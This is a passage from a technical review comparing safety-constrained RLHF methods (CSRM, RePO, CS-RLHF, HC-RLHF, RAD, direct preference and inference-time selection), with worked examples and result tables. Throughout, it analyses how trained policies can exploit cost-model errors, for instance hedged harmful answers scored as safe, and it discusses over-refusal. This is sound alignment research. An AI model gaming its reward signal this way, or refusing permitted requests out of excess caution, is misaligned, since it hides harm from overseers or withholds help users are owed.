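A cost model normally learns one definition of harm and applies it everywhere. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande et al., 2026) introduces CSRM, a scorer that reads a written set of safety rules along with the conversation. Its score is the log-odds that the response is safe under those rules. Higher scores mean safer responses, so a developer would reverse the sign to use the score as a cost.

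Like Safe RLHF's cost model, CSRM trains on labels and rankings together. Jiang and colleagues argue that ordinary safety classifiers make poor training rewards because their probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, and so give little information about how severe a violation is. The same weakness could explain why Dai and colleagues' label-only classifier failed.

Much of the training data pairs the same conversation with different rules. In some examples, a language model invents a new category that the response violates, and adding that category changes the label to "unsafe". In others, the scorer must give the same response a lower safety score under a strict version of a rule than under a more lenient one. Because the response's wording stays the same, alarming words alone cannot produce the difference in labels or scores.

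The researchers kept a pair of rules only if, with 95% confidence, the strict version caught more than 95% of the violations that the lenient version caught. They checked 100 of these pairs by hand and agreed with the intended order for 85. The printed formula for the ranking loss rewards a higher safety score under the strict rule, the reverse of what the text describes, so it is worth checking before reimplementing the method.

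#### Scores on fixed answers

CSRM reached an F1 of 0.941 on XSTest and 0.831 on OR-Bench, another over-refusal benchmark, compared with 0.836 and 0.784 for LlamaGuard-3-8B. These benchmarks contain only prompts, so Jiang and colleagues turned each prompt into a mock response by putting a word of agreement in front of it. The scores measure how well CSRM distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, not how often a policy trained with it refuses.

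CSRM's scores also matched real frequencies better. On BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, its calibration error was 0.017, where 0 is perfect, against 0.119 for LlamaGuard-3-8B. Jiang and colleagues credit the strict and lenient pairs with most of the improvement in calibration. But in their ablation on BeaverTails, adding those pairs lowered the error only from 0.056 to 0.049, and then adding the invented categories lowered it to 0.017. The order of the additions may have affected how much each one lowered the error.

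A further test measured how closely CSRM follows its rules. With a strict rule, it flagged 84% of the responses that violated a chosen category. Deleting the category lowered this rate by only 12.5 percentage points, but replacing it with a rule that explicitly allowed the content lowered it by 70.8 points. CSRM apparently flags some content as harmful even without a rule against it, so a team that wants to permit such content should explicitly allow it in the rules.

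#### Policies trained with CSRM

Jiang and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for five settings with different safety rules, including a film studio and a language-learning service. The reward was a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score from either CSRM or another model. The table averages the results across the five settings for REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning method similar to PPO but without a critic.

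| Source of the safety score | Safety (0 to 1) | Helpfulness (up to 5) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| CSRM | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

CSRM had the best combined score in all five settings, and also with an offline training method. It improved both safety and helpfulness compared with LlamaGuard. This fits the view that a more graded score makes a better training signal, though CSRM had also been trained to read unfamiliar rules, which may also have helped. Two of LlamaGuard's five rows are identical, which may be a copying error, so its averages are less certain.

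CSRM was more helpful but less safe than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in every setting. Its average shortfall from a perfect safety score was about twice as large. Jiang and colleagues interpret the Llama model's high safety as excessive caution, which is plausible given its low helpfulness, but a developer with a strict harm limit might still prefer that model.

Jiang and colleagues say they did not specifically study reward hacking, including responses that follow the letter of a rule while still serving the user's intent. CSRM was also trained on WildGuardMix, the dataset in which no refusal of a harmful prompt is labeled harmful. Nobody has checked whether it learned to score responses as safe because they contain refusal wording.

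### Fresh red-team data between rounds

These repairs can go out of date as the policy changes, so a team also needs new data. Dai and colleagues credit their red-teaming between rounds with making the policy less harmful, but they didn't test training without it, so its separate effect is unknown. They looked for harmful answers regardless of predicted cost. To correct the cost model where it misses harm, a team should also search for harmful answers with low predicted costs and label those first. It should keep some attacks out of training for the final evaluation.

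### Which repair fits which error

| Repair | Error it addresses | Policy trained against it? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only cost model with contrast examples | False alarms from alarming words | Yes | Moderate for the whole cost model; weak for leaving out rankings |
| Low-ranked refusals for harmless prompts | Scorer that overrates refusals | Yes, with a reward model | Fairly strong, from one before-and-after case |
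| Varied safe responses, as in Aegis2 | Missed harm behind refusal wording | No | Suggestive, from a comparison of different guards |
| Switching off network parts | Missed harm behind refusal wording | No | Strong on fixed guards, with more false alarms; unknown in training |
| Several scorers with a cautious rule | Mistakes that the scorers don't share | Yes, with reward models | Strong for rewards; untested for costs |
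| Rule-based rewards | Over-refusal, poor refusals and mixed answers | Yes | Strong for less over-refusal; less safe than human comparisons |
| CSRM | Coarse scores and a fixed definition of harm | Yes | Moderate; no specific test of gaming |
| Red-team data between rounds | Cost model out of date for the current policy | Yes | Weak, because no experiment isolates it |

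## Changing the constraint instead of the cost model

A limit on average cost allows some harm even when the cost model scores every answer correctly. Besides repairing the cost model, researchers have therefore also tried changing the constraint by penalizing each answer separately, testing the limit on held-out prompts, comparing whole distributions of costs, and removing the cost model from policy training. None of these changes corrects the score of a harmful answer that the cost model misses.

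### Safety compensation

When a constraint limits average cost, answers with very low costs can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, a policy answers two prompts, and the answers have costs of −10 and 5. The mean is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of 0 even though its second answer is harmful. One refusal with a cost of −10 can offset two such answers.

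Scoring mistakes make compensation worse. If the cost model scores a harmful answer at −5, that answer avoids the penalty and also offsets an openly harmful answer scored at +5.

To show the effect in training, Peng and colleagues chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B's mean cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers scored above 0. Training with the usual average limit made the policy only slightly safer. At the end, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 still scored above 0, compared with only a few under the researchers' proposed penalty. They counted unsafe answers with the training cost model, so these runs show compensation in the scores but do not measure true harm.

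### Penalizing each answer separately

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost in the training objective with the part of it that lies above 0:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\theta}\ \ \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\big[\max(C(x,y),\, 0)\big].$$

As is usual in a constrained problem, the policy maximizes the score while the penalty weight λ rises against it. An answer that scores 0 or below adds nothing to the penalty, however low its score. The two answers in the example now have penalties of 0 and 5, and nothing offsets the 5. The average penalty is zero only if no answer scores above 0, which is the strict per-response constraint that Dai and colleagues wrote down but did not train on.

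In each training step, the policy answers a batch of prompts, and the algorithm splits the answers at a cost of 0. Answers at or below 0 train the policy on reward alone. Answers above 0 train it on reward minus λ times cost, divided by $1+\lambda$. The weight then changes according to

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \min\big(\lambda_k + \alpha \cdot \text{mean of } \max(C, 0),\ \lambda_{\max}\big).$$

Unlike Safe RLHF's multiplier, this weight, λ, can never fall. Any false alarm raises it, so with a real cost model it will probably climb to its cap. Peng and colleagues let it range from 1 to 15 for Alpaca-7B, with a learning rate of 0.1. If the average penalty stayed at 0.5, λ would rise by 0.05 per update and go from 1 to the cap in 280 updates.

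The algorithm differs from the objective in how it treats refusals. Under the objective, a refusal scores better than a heavily penalized answer once λ is large enough. But in the algorithm, a refusal gets credit only for its reward, so training makes a refusal with below-average reward less likely, even when the other answers are harmful. The printed equations also clip reward and cost separately, which causes the same problem as in Safe RLHF's equations.

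#### Results on two models

Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B using the first-round reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues.

| Starting model | Method | Change in mean reward | Mean cost | Scored 0 or below | Judged safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
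| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Both judges rated RePO's answers safe most often. GPT-4o judged answers to mostly different prompts, on subjects such as physical safety and hate speech, so the gap between 96% and 72% doesn't measure missed harm. On Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated Safe RLHF's policy ten points safer than SACPO's, while GPT-4o rated it eight points less safe. Of these two methods, only Safe RLHF trained its policy against the cost model, so its advantage under the cost model may partly come from exploiting that model's errors, though the change of prompts could also explain the reversal.

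Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification alone, but other settings differed too. For Alpaca-7B, they used the policy that Dai and colleagues had released. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained both policies, but RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's, and they scaled RePO's reward down to a twentieth.

RePO's mean costs are also far below 0, although its objective doesn't reward reducing them below 0. This may be because refusals of harmful prompts score that low. The paper reports no refusal rates for harmless prompts, so RePO's effect on over-refusal is unknown.

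### Rectification and missed harm

The following analysis is this reference's own and applies RePO's penalty to the earlier example, in which a policy can refuse a harmful request, give a hedged harmful answer that the cost model misses, or give an openly harmful one.

| Answer | Reward | Measured cost | Rectified score | Rectified score with true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −2 | −8 | −2 | −2 |
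| Hedged harmful answer | 3 | −1 | 3 | 3 − 4λ |
| Openly harmful answer | 4 | 5 | 4 − 5λ | 4 − 5λ |

With rectification, the hedged answer scores highest for every λ above 0.2. Under Safe RLHF's score, the refusal overtook it at a λ of about 0.71, because the refusal's cost of −8 added to its score. Rectification removes that bonus, so the refusal can't score highest at any λ. RePO's λ starts at 1, so the hedged answer would have the best score throughout training.

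With true costs, the refusal would be optimal once λ exceeded 1.25, and λ would eventually rise that far. With the scoring error, a policy that always gives the hedged answer has an average penalty of exactly 0, so λ stops rising and the policy satisfies the strict constraint even though every answer is harmful.

Whether rectification is worse than an average limit depends on the limit. In the earlier example, the best policy had a true mean cost of 4 with rectification and about 4.2 with an average limit of 0. With an average limit of −3, the true mean cost was only about 0.6, because the policy had to refuse 29% of the time. In this example, the push towards extreme refusals prevented some of the harm that the cost model missed.

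The same change helps on harmless requests. In the earlier example, the refusal scored higher than the useful answer when λ was above 5/6. After rectification, the useful answer, with a reward of 3 and a cost of −2, scores higher at any λ because the refusal's reward is only −2.

A team could penalise the hedged answer by moving the threshold for each answer from 0 to −3. The hedged answer would then score $3 - 2\lambda$ and lose to the refusal for λ above 2.5. But the useful answer to the harmless request would score $3 - \lambda$ and lose to a refusal for λ above 5. Between those values, training would favour the right answer to both requests. RePO's λ would not stay in that range, because the useful answer still breaks the new threshold and would keep pushing λ up. The team would therefore need to cap λ low enough to avoid over-refusal.

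### A fixed penalty on the average

CS-RLHF also uses a rectified penalty, but Pandit and colleagues apply it after averaging:

$$\max_\theta\ J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}\,[C(x,y)] - d,\ 0\big).$$

$J_R$ is the mean reward and $d$ is the cost limit. If two answers have costs of −10 and 5, their mean cost is below 0, so with $d = 0$ the penalty is zero. The first answer can therefore still compensate for the second. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". They chose this because limiting the cost of every answer would make training depend on the worst violation, which they consider brittle.

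Their cost model limits compensation in another way, by keeping scores between 0 and 1, so no refusal can score −10 and offset several harmful answers. But if harmless answers score 0 and harmful ones score 1, a limit of $d$ still allows a fraction $d$ of the answers to be harmful.

The method's name, Certifiable Safe-RLHF, refers to a theorem about the penalty. Let $v$ be the amount by which the best policy under the penalty exceeds the limit. The theorem assumes that every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and concludes that $v$ is at most $\epsilon$ if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$.

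The printed proof needs a stronger assumption. It takes the mean reward of $\pi^*$ to be at least 0, which need not hold if rewards can be negative. A correct bound follows directly from the fact that $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ under the penalty:

$$J_R(\hat\pi) - \lambda v \ \ge\ J_R(\pi^*), \quad\text{so}\quad v \ \le\ \frac{J_R(\hat\pi) - J_R(\pi^*)}{\lambda}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the difference in the numerator is at most $R_{\max}$, and the theorem holds. If they lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the difference can be twice as large, so λ must be at least $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$.

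A small example shows that the factor of two matters. Suppose a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of 0, a harmful answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the limit is 0. For $\epsilon = 0.6$, the published condition requires a λ of at least 1.67. At λ = 1.7, the refusal scores −1 and the harmful answer scores −0.7, so the best policy always gives the harmful answer and exceeds the limit by 1. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how the answers rank, so the condition should depend on the range of the rewards, not their largest absolute value.

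The theorem leaves out the KL penalty used in training. Including it adds $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})/\lambda$ to the bound. The result also applies to the best possible policy, which PPO may not find.

Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate fixed value of λ by experiment instead of setting it from the theorem. In one comparison, with λ varying between 3 and 10, about half of the unsafe jailbreak answers dropped below the cost model's cut-off. With λ fixed at 30, all answers did, but many lost much of their reward. If rewards ranged over 20 points, the corrected bound at λ = 30 would still allow a violation of 0.67 on a cost scale from 0 to 1.

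### A test on held-out prompts

A policy can meet the limit on its training prompts and exceed it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* with HC-RLHF, a method that tests the policy before releasing it.

The method first divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. During training, the policy must satisfy a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

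$$\text{mean cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation of cost} \ \le\ \tau.$$

$K$ depends on the required confidence, the batch size and the size of the test set. Chittepu and colleagues inflate it because training checks the constraint many times, which makes a lucky pass more likely. Afterwards, the policy answers the $n$ test prompts, and a one-sided t-test gives an upper bound on its mean cost:

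$$U = \bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

$\bar{C}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. If $U$ is at or below the limit, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on the base model.

Suppose the mean cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 5, the limit is 0 and $\delta$ is 0.1. The policy passes with 4,000 test prompts, where the upper bound is about −0.10, but fails with 1,000, where the bound is just above 0. The printed algorithm compares the bound with 0 whatever the limit is, so with a limit of −3 the test is three points too lenient unless the user first subtracts the limit from the costs.

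The pessimistic constraint has a side effect on refusals. According to the published gradient formula, lowering an answer's cost stops helping once that cost is $1/K$ standard deviations below the mean, and lowering it further counts against the answer. With a batch of 64 and 4,000 test prompts, $1/K$ is about 1.5. The constraint therefore discourages extremely low costs somewhat, but it still limits an average, so low-cost answers can offset high-cost ones.

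#### What the guarantee promises

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method returns a policy whose mean cost exceeds the limit with probability at most $\delta$. The proof assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. The researchers point out that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection, which would violate the second assumption.

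They ran 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, and a $\delta$ of 0.1. All 30 policies passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a larger held-out set. Zero failures in 30 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, so the result is consistent with the guarantee but doesn't show that the method does much better.

A second experiment, with Llama3.2-3B, tested limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with one run for each method and limit. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 other prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties.

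### Comparing whole distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison between the trained policy's distribution of costs and the reference policy's. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the trained policy's cost is no higher than the reference policy's at any quantile, from the lowest-cost responses to the highest.

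True dominance would rule out making the worst answers worse in return for cheaper refusals. But it is hard to optimize directly, so RAD uses a substitute:

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q),\ 0\big)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa.$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. During training, the algorithm samples answers from both policies, sorts their costs into quantiles and compares the quantiles. It computes a gradient for the policy using an approximation from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another, and enforces the constraint with a multiplier.

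The substitute counts quantiles where the policy has improved and ignores those where it has become worse. An invented example with four equally likely answers shows the consequence:

| | Lowest cost | Second | Third | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −4 | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| Trained policy | −12 | −2 | 1 | 8 |
| Counted improvement | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average counted improvement is 2, so the trained policy meets a requirement of 2 even though its worst answer has become more harmful. The whole gain comes from one extreme refusal. Chittepu and colleagues note that the measure alone does not certify dominance. A team can check for dominance by reversing the subtraction and confirming that the result is zero. Here the result is 0.75, so the trained policy fails the check.

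RAD can also weight the quantiles. With equal weights, every part of the distribution counts equally, while putting all the weight on the top quarter makes the constraint depend only on the worst 25% of costs. With those weights, the trained policy in the example would show no improvement and fail. Each choice of weights corresponds to a spectral risk measure, a type of risk measure from finance, and Chittepu and colleagues prove that improvement under weighted dominance also improves the matching risk measure.

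In reported experiments, RAD made policies less harmful than Safe RLHF did, including on HarmBench, a benchmark outside the training distribution, while remaining competitive in helpfulness. But weighting the top of the cost distribution can backfire when harmful answers get low scores, because a constraint on only the top quarter does not count them.

### Sampling error and misjudged harm

The guarantees of HC-RLHF and RAD concern costs from the learned model. For any policy,

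$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true cost}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{measured cost}] + \mathbb{E}[\text{true cost} - \text{measured cost}].$$

HC-RLHF's test puts an upper bound on the first term on the right. More test prompts tighten that bound but don't help estimate the second term, because the test never measures true cost. In the example with 4,000 prompts, the margin for sampling error was 0.10. If the cost model scores 10% of answers five points too low, the true mean is +0.3, which is 0.5 above the measured mean, and the policy breaks the limit while passing the test.

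Another problem with HC-RLHF is that its cost scores have no fixed zero point, because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, without safety labels. A certified mean cost below 0 therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed level of harm, even if the model ranks every pair correctly. RAD avoids this particular problem because it compares two policies, so any constant shift in the scores cancels.

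The statistical method is still useful if human judgements replace the learned costs, as in the final check described earlier. The guarantee would then cover harm as humans judge it on that mix of prompts.

### Limiting how good a score can get

An upper limit on cost doesn't set a point at which the policy should stop lowering its cost score. A method by Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) adds such a stopping point for rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes and reimplements this method.

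The researchers first train policies to maximize the reward model's score without a KL penalty, and plot that reward against a gold judge's score. The reward at which the gold score peaks, called the proxy point, becomes the target. They then train a new policy to stay close to the starting policy, subject to the constraint that it reaches the target. Once it does, a higher reward brings no benefit. The reimplementation uses a single reward model, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues used several component rewards.

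For a cost model, the equivalent would be a floor as well as a ceiling:

$$c_{\text{floor}} \ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,[C(x,y)] \ \le\ \tau.$$

Nobody in this literature appears to have tested such a floor. To find the right value, the team would need runs that combine reward and cost at a fixed λ, because a policy trained only to lower its cost will probably refuse everything. Its true harm may then stay low, and the plot would show no turning point. The team would also have to track both over-refusal and judged harm.

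A floor on the average also lets very low-scoring refusals offset openly harmful answers, since together they can produce a mean between the floor and the ceiling. A floor on each answer avoids this because refusals get no extra credit for scores below it. With the floor at −4, neither version catches a hedged harmful answer that scores −1, because that score is within the allowed range.

### Training directly on preferences

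Some methods avoid scoring new answers during training. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO) and use a fixed set of comparisons. If people preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

The policy's own probabilities, relative to the reference policy's, take the place of the reward model's scores.

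SACPO, a stepwise method from Wachi and colleagues, applies this idea to helpfulness and safety in turn. In theory, this gives the same result as training once on $R - \lambda C$ with a fixed λ. Peng and colleagues copied their settings from Wachi and colleagues, with λ set to 4. SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead turns the constrained problem into a single round of supervised learning.

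*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) points out that ordinary RLHF keeps using the reward model to score new samples, which may be unlike anything in that model's training data. Direct methods avoid this particular problem because they never use a cost model to score such samples, and so cannot reinforce one because of a mistakenly favorable score.

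Errors in the preference data still affect the policy when there is no cost model. If annotators overlooked the harmful part of answers that begin with a refusal, the policy learns directly to prefer those answers. The loss also depends only on the difference between two answers, so training can make both less likely and shift probability to answers nobody has labelled. This is one way direct methods can overoptimize, and the decline in DPO's results at large KL distances, mentioned earlier, shows that overoptimization occurs in practice.

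SACPO has had mixed results against other methods. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, it did fairly well on Alpaca-7B, but on Llama3.2-3B it raised the safety rate, as judged by GPT-4o, by only three points. Pandit and colleagues had people compare SACPO's answers with CS-RLHF's on 1,172 prompts. The raters judged CS-RLHF's answer less harmful 554 times and SACPO's 509 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Skipping reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily make a policy more harmful, but these tests don't show that it prevents missed harm.

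### Leaving the weights frozen

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and choose among its answers. LARA, the inference-time method of Chittepu and colleagues, samples several answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$.

It sets λ once, in advance, using a small set of calibration prompts. For any candidate λ, the researchers estimate the mean cost of the best policy under the KL penalty. This mean never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the λ at which the mean meets the limit. For a Llama3.2-3B model, that λ was 0.6.

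A theorem bounds the error in this estimate, but the bound is very loose. If rewards and costs all lie between −1 and 1, λ is at most 1, and β is 1, then one part of the bound is about 1,500 divided by the square root of the number of answers sampled per prompt. Getting that part below 1 would take more than two million answers per prompt. The experiments are better evidence that the calibration works, because values of λ smaller than the calibrated one broke the cost limit and larger values met it but reduced reward more than necessary.

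Like the other guarantees, this one applies to the learned cost. Chittepu and colleagues selected three sets of answers, with λ set to 0, 0.6 and 2. Safe RLHF's unified cost model rated the answers at λ = 0 as highly harmful and the others as much safer, but GPT-4o-mini, an independent judge, gave all three sets similar harmlessness ratings.

The researchers think that GPT-4o-mini does not clearly separate helpfulness from harmlessness. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models, and they recommend relying on the learned models. But GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings rose steadily when they raised λ for another decoding method, so it can detect some differences in harmlessness. Part of the improvement in cost may therefore not correspond to less harm. Human labels on the selected answers would help settle the question.

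Pandit and colleagues also propose a version of CS-RLHF for choosing among sampled answers. Choosing answers by score favours those whose cost the model underestimates, just as training does. They show that when the scorers make errors, drawing more candidates may stop helping.

Frozen weights limit the damage because the selected answer must be among those sampled. Choosing from $N$ answers can therefore make any particular answer at most $N$ times as likely. If the reference policy gives a hedged harmful answer 1% of the time, choosing from 10 answers can raise that to at most 9.6%, and choosing from 100 to at most 63%. Training the policy could raise it to nearly 100%.

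The candidates also keep coming from the same policy, so the error rates a team measures on that policy's answers before deployment stay valid for the candidates as long as the prompts don't change. A policy in training, by contrast, produces answers that differ more and more from the audited ones. The team still has to label the selected answers separately, because those are the ones whose harm the cost model is most likely to have underestimated.
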